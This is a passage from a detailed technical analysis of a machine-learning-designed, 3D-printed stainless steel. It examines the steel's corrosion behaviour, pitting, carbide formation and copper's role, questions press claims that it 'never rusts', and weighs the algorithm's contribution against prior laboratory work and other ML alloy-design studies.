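The steel corrodes at a measured rate of 0.105 millimetres a year, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. At that rate, a plate with salt water on both sides would lose 2.1 millimetres in ten years. This contradicts Nanowerk's headline, which calls the steel "rust-proof", as well as the investor article and the title of Supercar Blondie's *Scientists create incredibly strong steel that never rusts*, which both describe it as a steel "that never rusts".

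Many high-performance rust-protection products are reported to limit corrosion to 0.025 millimetres a year, according to Xinhua's *Researchers develop self-repairing coating to extend rust protection* (2026). The new steel's rate is about four times that, and close to the long-term average for unprotected carbon steel in seawater, usually given as 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a year. This doesn't mean the new steel is as vulnerable as carbon steel, because its rate comes from a short laboratory test and the carbon steel average comes from years of immersion. But a stainless steel with an intact film normally loses a few thousandths of a millimetre a year or less, so either the film on the new steel was not fully protective during the test, or the test disturbed it.

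Beating AISI 420 is a modest achievement, because many other stainless steels resist corrosion better. AISI 420 has only 12–14% chromium, and it has at least 0.15% carbon, often about 0.3%, to make it hard enough for knives. The corrosion rates below come from different tests, and those marked "about" are conversions.

| Steel | Test conditions | Corrosion current (microamperes per cm²) | Corrosion rate (mm a year) |
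|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI-designed weathering steel | Simulated marine environment | – | about 0.6 |
| Printed 431, tempered | 3.5% salt | 15.8 | 0.153 |
| New steel | Salt water | about 10 | 0.105 |
| Printed 431 with 2.5% copper, tempered | 3.5% salt | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| Type 316 | 0.05% salt, still water | 0.2–0.3 | about 0.003 |
| Printed 316L | – | 0.042 | about 0.0004 |

The two 431 steels are the closest comparison, since they come from Zhu's laboratory and were printed by the same method. Grade 431 is a martensitic stainless steel with about 16.5% chromium. The version with 2.5% copper corroded a fifth as fast as the new steel, but its tensile strength was about 140 MPa lower.

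Type 316 and its low-carbon version, 316L, are the usual choice for marine fittings. Brownlie and colleagues measured type 316 in very dilute salt water and found that stainless steels in still water corroded faster as the salt concentration rose. In seawater, the gap between 316 and the new steel would therefore be smaller than the thirtyfold to fiftyfold difference in the table. The corrosion current for printed 316L, from *Machine learning enhanced metal 3D printing* (Yuanjie Zhang and colleagues, International Journal of Extreme Manufacturing, 2025), is less than 1/200 of the new steel's. The researchers also used their steel to produce oxygen in an alkaline solution, so they may not have measured the current in salt water. The exact ratio is uncertain, but 316L clearly resists corrosion better. It is also far weaker, with a tensile strength of 609 MPa in that study.

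Manufactur3D's article could give readers the opposite impression, because one of its charts shows samples designed with machine learning outperforming other stainless steels on corrosion current. That chart appears to come from the 316L study.

### Pitting

An average corrosion rate is calculated as if the whole surface wore away evenly, but stainless steel in salt water tends to corrode in pits. Chloride breaks the protective film at a weak point, such as a pore or an impurity, and the exposed metal dissolves. The dissolved metal reacts with water to form acid, and the metal's positive charge draws in more chloride. The acid and chloride keep the film from re-forming inside the pit, while the surface around it stays bright.

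If the 67 milligrams in the example above all came from pits covering 1% of the surface, the pits would average 0.86 millimetres deep after a month. Weighing the sample would still give a rate of 0.105 millimetres a year. Deep pits are particularly dangerous in a steel this strong because cracks can start from them, and a crack less than a millimetre deep could break a heavily loaded part if the steel's toughness is only moderate.

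Engineers make a first estimate of resistance to pitting from the composition, using the pitting resistance equivalent number:

PREN = Cr + 3.3Mo + 16N,

with each symbol standing for a weight percentage. The new steel scores 15. AISI 420 scores about 13, and type 316 scores about 25 because it contains 2–3% molybdenum. Leaving out molybdenum made the new steel cheaper, but it also removed one of the most effective elements against pitting. The formula is rough, and it doesn't account for chromium that is tied up in carbides.

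How a steel is printed also affects its corrosion resistance. *CorrosionOptiMap links additive manufacturing process parameters* analysed 77 samples of 316L printed by LPBF. Surface roughness and shape influenced the corrosion rate most, while pores and spatter (droplets thrown out of the melt) most influenced the voltage at which pitting began. A printed steel can therefore have a low corrosion rate and still pit easily. Yuanjie Zhang and colleagues found that porosity affected corrosion resistance more than any other factor they examined, and they adjusted the printer's settings to reduce it from 0.57% to below 0.1%.

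To test for pitting, researchers raise the voltage until the current jumps, which shows that the film has broken down. They then lower the voltage to see whether the film re-forms. *Corrosion resistance of a high strength Nickel-free austenitic stainless steel* used this method in a solution close to 3.5% salt and found that the film on a printed steel survived up to 1,187 millivolts. Tests in ferric chloride, which quickly pits vulnerable steels, supported the result. Press accounts of the new steel mention neither a breakdown voltage nor an examination for pits.

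Moving water can also change the result. Brownlie and colleagues fired jets of salt water at several steels, including 316 and 15-5PH. When the water carried sand, the sand repeatedly stripped off the film. A low corrosion rate in still water would therefore not show that the new steel is suitable for a pump that handles sandy seawater.

### How carbides take chromium out of the metal

The new steel's 0.16% carbon helps to make it strong, but carbon also combines with chromium. The most common carbide in stainless steels is Cr₂₃C₆, in which every gram of carbon ties up

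(23 × 52.00) / (6 × 12.01) = 16.6 grams of chromium.

If all the carbon in 100 grams of the new steel formed this carbide, it would bind 2.7 of the 15 grams of chromium. The other 12.3 grams would be dissolved in the remaining metal, which would contain 12.7% chromium on average, still above 11%. The same calculation for an AISI 420 with 13% chromium and 0.3% carbon gives only 8.5% chromium in the remaining metal, which helps explain why that grade is easy to outperform in corrosion resistance.

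Chromium is scarcer close to each carbide than the average suggests. A carbide contains almost six times as much chromium per unit of volume as the steel, and it takes this chromium from the metal immediately around it. If a carbide 20 nanometres across lowered the chromium content of the surrounding metal evenly from 15% to 11%, the depleted zone would extend about 16 nanometres from its surface. In practice the chromium content is lowest right beside the carbide and rises further out. When carbides line the boundaries between crystals, the depleted zones can join up and give corrosion a continuous path through the metal.

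The worst case for the new steel is unlikely, because some of the carbon stays in the martensite and austenite, and carbides usually contain some iron in place of chromium. If 15% of the steel were austenite containing 0.6% carbon, the austenite alone would hold more than half of the steel's carbon, and the rest could bind at most 1.2% chromium.

One way to avoid the problem is to use very little carbon. The cheap grade with 10.5–11% chromium contains less than 0.02% carbon, which can bind only about 0.3% chromium. Even so, annealing still produces chromium carbides along its crystal boundaries. Luo and colleagues could not remove nearly all the carbon without losing much of the martensite's hardness.

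### Whether copper keeps the chromium in place

Luo and colleagues credit the copper particles with protecting the steel. According to Manufactur3D's account of their explanation, the particles expelled chromium as they formed, which kept the chromium evenly distributed through the metal, without depleted zones.

The copper particles plausibly expel chromium as they grow. Copper and chromium hardly dissolve in each other as solids, so the particles should contain almost no chromium, which researchers can confirm by mapping the elements under a microscope. But the effect is very small. If all the copper formed particles, they would fill about 0.5% of the steel's volume and displace the same share of its chromium, or about 0.08 grams per 100 grams of steel. This would raise the chromium content of the remaining metal from 15.0% to about 15.1%. Carbides could remove more than thirty times as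 much chromium from the surrounding metal as the copper particles would add.

Chromium enrichment could be greater close to the copper particles. If a particle 10 nanometres across pushed all its chromium into a surrounding layer 5 nanometres thick, that layer would contain about 17% chromium. Beside a carbide, the extra chromium might partly replace what the carbide had removed. But replacing all the chromium that one 20-nanometre carbide takes from its surroundings would require about 37 such copper particles. Expelled chromium also gathers around the particles at first, which makes its distribution less even until it spreads.

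The order in which carbides and copper particles form is another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues cite measurements on a medium-carbon steel in which carbides formed before copper particles during tempering at 450–600 °C, a range that includes the new steel's tempering temperature of 480 °C. *Effects of Tempering on Microstructure and Properties* (2024), a study of copper-bearing 431 steel, reports carbides in the printed metal even before tempering. After an hour at 600 °C, the carbides were 17 to 23 nanometres across and the copper particles were 3 to 11. If the new steel behaves the same way, much of its chromium is already in carbides when the copper starts to expel it.

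The earlier 431 experiment provides good evidence that copper reduces corrosion. Zhu and colleagues printed and tempered both versions in the same way, and adding 2.5% copper lowered the corrosion rate by a factor of almost eight. But expelled chromium can't explain that result either, because even 2.5% copper would raise the chromium content of the surrounding metal by only about 0.4 percentage points. Copper also didn't prevent carbides from forming. The team found them alongside the copper particles and concluded that both increased with the copper content.

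### Other ways the steel could resist corrosion

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proposed different reasons for copper's benefit. Copper stabilises austenite, and their steel with 2.5% copper contained 18% austenite, about twice as much as the steel without copper. They expected the austenite to make the film more stable. They also suggested that copper helps the film stick by distorting the crystal, and that it increases the share of chromium in the film. The extra chromium would matter most, because the film is so thin that a tiny amount could change its composition considerably. Researchers could check whether copper has this effect by measuring the film's composition on steels with and without it.

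Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Enhancing the corrosion resistance of selective laser melted 15-5PH martensite stainless steel*, used heat treatment to improve another printed steel, 15-5PH. It too ended up with copper-rich particles, about 10 nanometres across, and 18–25% austenite. Because the particles and the austenite appeared during the same treatment, their effects are hard to separate. 15-5PH also has about five times as much copper as the new steel, so copper may have less effect in the new one. A straight line between the two 431 results gives a rough estimate of 0.121 millimetres a year for a steel with 0.6% copper. The new steel's rate of 0.105 is close to that, though the new steel also differs from 431 in its chromium, carbon and tempering.

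Tempering at 480 °C could explain much of the rest. Standard diffusion data suggest that a chromium atom travels only about 10 nanometres in six hours at that temperature, compared with more than 50 in one hour at 600 °C. That makes it hard for a carbide to collect enough chromium to grow to 20 nanometres. Carbon moves much faster, so it may go into the austenite or form carbides made mostly of iron, which take up less chromium.

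This would fit with the new steel corroding about a third more slowly than printed 431 without copper, even though the new steel has less chromium and more carbon. If all the carbon in both steels formed Cr₂₃C₆, the surrounding metal would have 12.7% chromium in the new steel and 15% in 431. If the two corrosion tests were comparable, something other than the total amount of chromium must have helped, and the obvious candidates are the lower tempering temperature and the 0.6% copper.

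At a low tempering temperature, however, chromium from further away can't easily move in to replace what any carbides have taken up, so the depleted zones may be narrow but severe. Handbooks therefore warn that tempering martensitic stainless steels in roughly this range can reduce their resistance to corrosion as well as to impact. Any separation of iron and chromium near 475 °C would also leave regions with less chromium.

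Printing may have given the steel an advantage over AISI 420 before tempering began. Cast and forged AISI 420 often contains carbides a micrometre or more across, which form during slow cooling and can survive later heat treatment. In printing, the laser melts all the metal, which then solidifies within moments, leaving little time for such large carbides to grow. A printed sample of AISI 420 would be a fairer comparison than a conventional one. To isolate the effect of copper, the team would need to print the new steel with and without copper, temper both versions at 480 °C, and measure their corrosion rates and the chromium around their carbides.

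## How much the machine learning contributed

The AI that Luo and colleagues used consisted of small statistical models, fitted to a table of known steels, and a search algorithm that tried out recipes on those models. They did not use a chatbot to invent recipes or a software agent to run the laboratory. The researchers assembled the table, listed the 81 features, set the goals, printed the steel and tested it. Software of this kind usually runs on an ordinary computer, and it contains no metallurgical information beyond what the researchers put into the table and the features.

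Some alloy designers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Large Language Model‐Informed Dual‐Track AI Framework*, a team gave one a collection of metallurgical knowledge and had it write explicit design rules for superalloys, which keep their strength at high temperatures. One rule was to keep the ratio of aluminium to titanium low, so the metal would be less likely to crack as it solidified. The team then checked the rule with thermodynamic calculations. People did that kind of reasoning for the new steel, so the algorithm's contribution depends on how much they already knew.

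### A close relative of AISI 431

The researchers already knew a good deal, because Zhu's laboratory had printed several versions of AISI 431, a martensitic stainless steel common in aircraft and marine equipment. The table compares the standard limits for 431, the copper-bearing version the laboratory printed in 2024, and the new steel.

| | AISI 431, standard limits | Printed 431 with copper (2024) | New steel |
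|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chromium (weight %) | 15–17 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Nickel | 1.25–2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Manganese | up to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Silicon | up to 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Carbon | up to 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Copper | – | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Aluminium | – | – | 0.4 |
| Best tempering found | – | 600 °C, 1 hour | 480 °C, 6 hours |

The new steel's carbon, chromium, manganese and silicon fall within the limits for 431. Its nickel is 0.7 percentage points above the limit, and it contains copper and aluminium, which the standard doesn't call for. The extra nickel, the copper and the aluminium together make up 1.7% of the steel's weight. The 2024 powder already had slightly more nickel than the standard allows.

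The steel contains 15% chromium, the lowest amount the standard permits. This may be a coincidence, since 15 is a round number, but it would also be expected if the researchers had limited the search to the 431 range and the search had lowered chromium as far as that range allowed.

The additions have precedents too. Copper particles harden 15-5PH, and nickel-aluminium particles harden PH 13-8 Mo, a stainless steel with about 13% chromium, 8% nickel and 1% aluminium. Zhu's laboratory had also cited a 2015 study of a steel hardened by both kinds of particle. In *Machine Learning Customized Novel Material for Energy-Efficient 4D Printing*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier LDED steel in which nickel-aluminium particles formed during printing. They report that maraging steels are usually heat-treated at 450–550 °C for three to nine hours, a range that includes six hours at 480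 °C.

### What the laboratory had already achieved

In 2023 Zhu's laboratory reported printing 431 steel with 0 to 3.5% copper and getting the best mechanical properties at 2.5%. For *Effects of Tempering on Microstructure and Properties*, the researchers kept the copper at 2.5% and varied the tempering time. They mixed copper powder into 431 powder, printed blocks ten layers high and tensile-tested three bars for each condition. The paper compares the results with other groups' measurements of 431 without copper.

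| Steel | Heat treatment | Tensile strength (MPa) | Yield strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Printed 431 | 680 °C, 2 hours | 905 | – | 16.3 |
| Printed 431 | Three steps, up to 1,050 °C | 1,283 | – | 14.5 |
| Forged 431 | Three steps, up to 1,070 °C | 1,645 | 1,080 | 13 |
| Printed 431 with 2.5% copper | None | 1,353 | 1,003 | 11.8 |
| Printed 431 with 2.5% copper | 600 °C, half an hour | 1,551 | 1,291 | 16.4 |
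| Printed 431 with 2.5% copper | 600 °C, 1 hour | 1,611 | 1,334 | 16.3 |
| Printed 431 with 2.5% copper | 600 °C, 2 hours | 1,371 | 1,052 | 13.9 |
| New steel | 480 °C, 6 hours | 1,713 | 1,502 | 15.5 |

By 2024, the laboratory had a printed stainless steel without cobalt or molybdenum that, after one hour of tempering, had a strength of 1,611 MPa and stretched by 16.3% before breaking. The new steel is 102 MPa stronger but stretches slightly less. Strength multiplied by elongation differs by about 1% or less between the two steels, so breaking a bar of either takes roughly the same energy.

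Yield strength improved more, by 168 MPa. This matters because engineers usually design parts to stay below the yield point. The new steel passes the 1,380 MPa threshold for ultrahigh strength, which the 2024 steel just missed. The scatter between bars is much too small to explain the gain, although differences in the powder batch or the shape of the test bars could account for some of it.

Tempering made the 2024 steel 19% stronger and raised its elongation by less than half, whereas it made the new steel about 30% stronger and doubled its elongation. But the two steels were about equally strong as printed, and the 2024 steel already stretched by 11.8%, compared with roughly 8% for the new one. The new steel's elongation therefore doubled partly because it started lower.

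The new treatment may suit thick parts better. At 600 °C, the 2024 steel lost 240 MPa of tensile strength between the first and second hours of tempering. This makes a thick part hard to temper evenly, because its surface heats up well before its centre. Changes are slower at 480 °C, so the timing may matter less, though only tests at other tempering times could confirm that.

The laboratory's 431 steel with 2.5% copper corroded about a fifth as fast as the new steel in salt water, but the new steel is better in other ways.

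### Refinement or discovery

A sceptic could reasonably call the new steel an improved 431. Before the machine-learning study, the laboratory knew that copper strengthened this kind of steel and that one short tempering could replace a three-step treatment. The aim was also similar. The 2024 paper's abstract uses the phrase "short-process fabrication", and *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* quotes Luo and colleagues calling their method a "low-cost, short-process strategy". If the dataset included the laboratory's copper-bearing steels, a high SHAP value for copper partly reflected what the laboratory had already found.

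The case for a discovery rests on the amounts of the ingredients and how they fit together. The laboratory had found that 2.5% copper worked best, yet the new steel is stronger with less than a quarter of that. The new steel is also tempered at 480 °C. The laboratory had previously chosen 600 °C because phase calculations and other groups' experiments indicated that copper particles form fastest near that temperature. According to the diffusion formula in the 2024 paper, copper diffuses about 500 times more slowly at 480 °C, so researchers thinking mainly about copper had little reason to try it.

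Changing one thing at a time can miss a combination like this, where the benefit appears only when the aluminium content and the tempering temperature change together. If a researcher added 0.4% aluminium to the 2024 steel but still tempered it at 600 °C, the nickel-aluminium particles might grow too large to add much strength, and aluminium would seem useless. If the researcher instead lowered the temperature without adding aluminium, copper particles might form too slowly, and the lower temperature would seem like a mistake.

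The laboratory's earlier experiments varied one factor at a time, with copper content in 2023 and tempering time in 2024. NSGA-III varies all the element contents and the treatment at once, so it can find combinations that those experiments could miss, provided the models have captured how the ingredients interact.

A metallurgist could also have chosen the ageing temperature without the software. The strongest standard condition of 15-5PH comes from ageing it at about 480 °C, so that temperature would have been an obvious one to try for anyone who started from that steel instead of 431. The algorithm therefore most plausibly helped to decide how far to cut the copper and how little aluminium and nickel would be enough. If it was responsible for the whole improvement over the 2024 steel, it added about 100 MPa of tensile strength and 170 MPa of yield strength, which is useful but far from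 enough to make this a new kind of steel.

### Experiments that could settle it

The laboratory could separate the effects of the recipe and the heat treatment with only four sets of bars, one for each combination of recipe (2024 or new) and heat treatment. If the 2024 recipe reached about 1,700 MPa after six hours at 480 °C, most of the gain would have come from the treatment rather than the new element contents. If it stayed near 1,600 MPa or dropped, the new contents would be essential.

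That would separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the treatment, but not the algorithm's contribution from that of the people using it. Separating those would require several metallurgists to design steels without the models, using the same dataset, permitted elements and number of attempts. If their best steels were consistently weaker or less ductile, the difference would be attributable to the models.

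Random recipes would make an easier comparison. The team could draw them from the same permitted ranges and print them. If p is the share of recipes in those ranges that would match the new steel, the chance that n random ones all fall short is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten recipes, this probability drops below 5% once p exceeds 26%, so ten failures in a row would be good evidence that fewer than about a quarter of the permitted recipes are as good as the algorithm's. Thirty failures would lower that figure to about 10%. Without such a test, many recipes close to 431 might do just as well when tempered at 480 °C.

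Researchers can run a cheaper test using steels that have already been measured, without making new ones. They hide most of the steels from the models, let the procedure pick a hidden one, reveal its properties, retrain the models and repeat, counting the picks needed to reach the best steel. Choosing at random from 100 steels takes about 50 picks on average, so a good procedure should need far fewer.

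*Toward ultra high strength high entropy alloys* used a similar resampling method to choose features for alloys with several main elements instead of one. The paper points out that features that make predictions accurate do not necessarily make the search efficient. Using features chosen for efficiency, the researchers made alloys with strengths of 2,800 to 3,000 MPa within five rounds of experiments.

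The five-stage workflow for the new steel, which Manufactur3D reproduces, runs from the dataset to the tested metal without any expert-chosen or random recipes for comparison. Press accounts don't mention any either. Manufactur3D reports that testing "confirmed the algorithm's predictions", but it doesn't give the predicted values. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models are accurate near this recipe, and a metallurgist might still have chosen an equally good one.

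### Other alloys designed with machine learning

Other teams have divided the work between people and software in different ways. In 2023, Tan and colleagues wanted a maraging steel that would harden during printing, as each new layer reheated the metal beneath it. They chose a compound of nickel and titanium, Ni₃Ti, for the strengthening particles, and decided that the steel should contain as little as possible of a brittle compound called Laves phase.

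The researchers simulated many random compositions and trained four types of model to reproduce the results. A random forest did best, with an R² above 0.99 against the simulations. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for compositions within limits they had set, such as 18–21% nickel. They simulated how fast particles would form in the shortlisted compositions, then chose one with 20.8% nickel, close to the upper limit.

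Tan and colleagues printed this steel by LDED and paused between layers, which let the metal cool enough to form more martensite. It reached 1,538 MPa without heat treatment, over 400 MPa more than an as-printed commercial maraging steel, and stretched by 8.1% before necking. The new steel's 15.5% elongation includes stretching after necking began, so the difference in ductility is smaller than it looks.

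Chaolin Tan, the lead author, later co-wrote the 2024 paper on tempering 431 with copper and worked with Su and colleagues on their 2025 design method, which focused on printability. Their models predicted cracking, carbide formation and how strongly the dissolved elements would restrict crystal growth as the metal solidified. Depending on how the team printed its one alloy, the elongation before necking ranged from 2.1% to 11.7%, and the yield strength varied by 707 MPa, about four times the difference between Zhu's 2024 steel and the new one.

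Sohail, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning design of ductile 2-GPa Alloys*, describe a stronger metal, which they cast and rolled instead of printing. They arrived at an alloy of iron, nickel, cobalt, aluminium and tantalum by repeatedly measuring alloys and updating their model. One version had a yield strength of 1,750 MPa and a tensile strength of 2,400 MPa, and stretched by 25% before necking. Changing the rolling and heat treatment gave yield strengths from 1,500 to 1,950 MPa. The ingredients are expensive because the alloy is more than a fifth cobalt and about 9% tantalum by weight.

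The structure of that alloy was largely a human idea. According to *Chinese Scientists Make Breakthrough in Designing Multicomponent Alloys* (2025), from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the researchers planned from the start to fill the metal with two kinds of particle. Hard particles would be difficult for dislocations to cut, and softer ones would deform and store dislocations, which would keep the metal hardening as it stretched. They included tantalum because it makes the hard particles harder to cut. Machine learning helped them find proportions that produced this structure, in which particles fill 82% of the volume.

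UQ-KGAT, the Northeastern University system that Stevenson describes, covers more of the work because it also chooses the printing settings. Its developers gave it a map of which variables affect which others, so it would not have to infer every relationship from a small dataset. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the search avoids recipes with high uncertainty.

The system used data from 142 samples of five LDED alloys to design a nickel alloy with a tensile strength of 1,307 MPa and an elongation of 22.2%. The alloy withstood 655 MPa at 900 °C, and pores took up only 0.038% of the volume of the best sample. The team then used data from the literature on 163 aluminium alloy samples to design an aluminium alloy for LPBF, which printed at 99.96% of full density. This second success, with a different metal and printing method, is evidence that the procedure itself works.

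| Alloy | Method | Alloys made | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New steel (2026) | Models of past measurements, one search | One reported | 1,713 MPa tensile, 15.5% elongation |
| Maraging steel (2023) | Models of simulations, one search | One | 1,538 MPa tensile, no heat treatment |
| Alloy designed for printability (2025) | Models of simulations, one search | One, printed several ways | 1,062–1,769 MPa yield |
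| Iron-nickel-cobalt-aluminium-tantalum alloy (2025) | Repeated rounds of experiments | Several | 1,750 MPa yield, 2,400 MPa tensile |
| UQ-KGAT alloys (2026) | Recipe and printing settings together | Two: nickel and aluminium | 1,307 MPa tensile (nickel); 99.96% dense (aluminium) |

The alloys' strength alone doesn't show which method is best, because the teams had different goals and worked with different metals. Luo and colleagues wanted a cheap stainless steel, which ruled out most of the elements that give the strongest alloy in the table its strength.

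### One pass or several rounds

Luo and colleagues went from old data to a finished recipe in a single pass. The alternative is a loop in which researchers make a few alloys, add the results to the dataset, retrain the models and choose the next few. *Accelerated search for materials with targeted properties by adaptive design* describes an early example. According to Mulukutla and colleagues, that loop took nine rounds and fewer than 40 alloys to find a good shape-memory alloy among 800,000 candidates.

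A loop can afford to take risks, because even a disappointing alloy improves the models. Many loops choose experiments by their *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting zero if it does not. For a prediction with average μ and standard deviation s, and a best result so far of b, this is

EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/s,

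where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z.

Suppose the best steel so far has a strength of 1,700 MPa. The models predict 1,710 MPa for candidate A, with an uncertainty of 10, and 1,680 MPa for candidate B, with an uncertainty of 80. The expected improvement is about 11 MPa for A and 23 MPa for B. Someone with only one attempt might prefer A, which will probably beat the current best slightly. In a loop, B is the better choice because it could turn out much stronger, and testing it will provide more information about an unfamiliar part of the range.

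Mulukutla and colleagues ran three rounds of 16 alloys in their BRAVE campaign. They chose the first 16 for variety, and only one was unusable. The optimiser picked the alloys for the later rounds and concentrated on those high in vanadium, which were strong but risky. Five of the second 16 formed sigma phase. The team then switched to a newer thermodynamic database and required candidates to have a single phase at 950 °C as well as 700 °C. In the third round, only three alloys formed sigma phase, but six others failed during cold rolling, which the models did not cover.

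The results still improved by the team's measure, which was how much of the range of possible trade-offs the best alloys dominated. This score rose by 24% in the second round and by 5% in the third, which produced the campaign's two strongest alloys. The best stretched by 50% and had a tensile strength of about 1,480 MPa when calculated from the bar's cross-section as it thinned, or around 990 MPa by the usual definition, which uses the original cross-section.

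Even with 48 alloys, it is hard to say how much the optimiser contributed. In an earlier campaign, the team's alloys had tensile strengths 1.4 to 2.9 times their yield strengths. In the BRAVE campaign, the ratio was above 3 for every single-phase alloy that the team tested successfully. The researchers also credit other changes they had made. They had added two elements, chosen more relevant goals, and started the models with data from the earlier campaign and a theory of how dissolved atoms strengthen metals.

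Unlike the published workflow for the new steel, BRAVE includes a comparison with chance. Four of its 33 usable alloys, all among the strongest, came from a group of about 100 compositions out of 27,240. Random selection would pick that many from the group only about once in 150,000 attempts. But the researchers defined the group after seeing which alloys were strongest, so these odds overstate how unlikely the result was. Random selection is also a weak baseline, because an expert with the same theory and earlier data might have tried high-vanadium alloys too.

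A second comparison, run entirely on a computer, tested how the optimiser handled risk. The optimiser did as well as a version that was given advance information on which alloys would fail, and it wasted about a fifth as many trials as a version that did not account for possible failures.

In BRAVE, 14 of the 32 alloys that the optimiser chose were unusable, so a team that made only one of them would have had a 44% chance of failure. Luo and colleagues took a smaller risk because their steel is very similar to 431, which Zhu's laboratory already knew how to print. That similarity also makes it harder to distinguish the algorithm's contribution from the laboratory's experience.

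A loop would also be practical for this steel. The laboratory had made its copper-bearing 431 by mixing powders, so it could try a new copper content by changing the mixture instead of ordering a new alloy. Printing and testing five or six recipes from the Pareto front would show whether the models rank them correctly, and the results could guide the next round.
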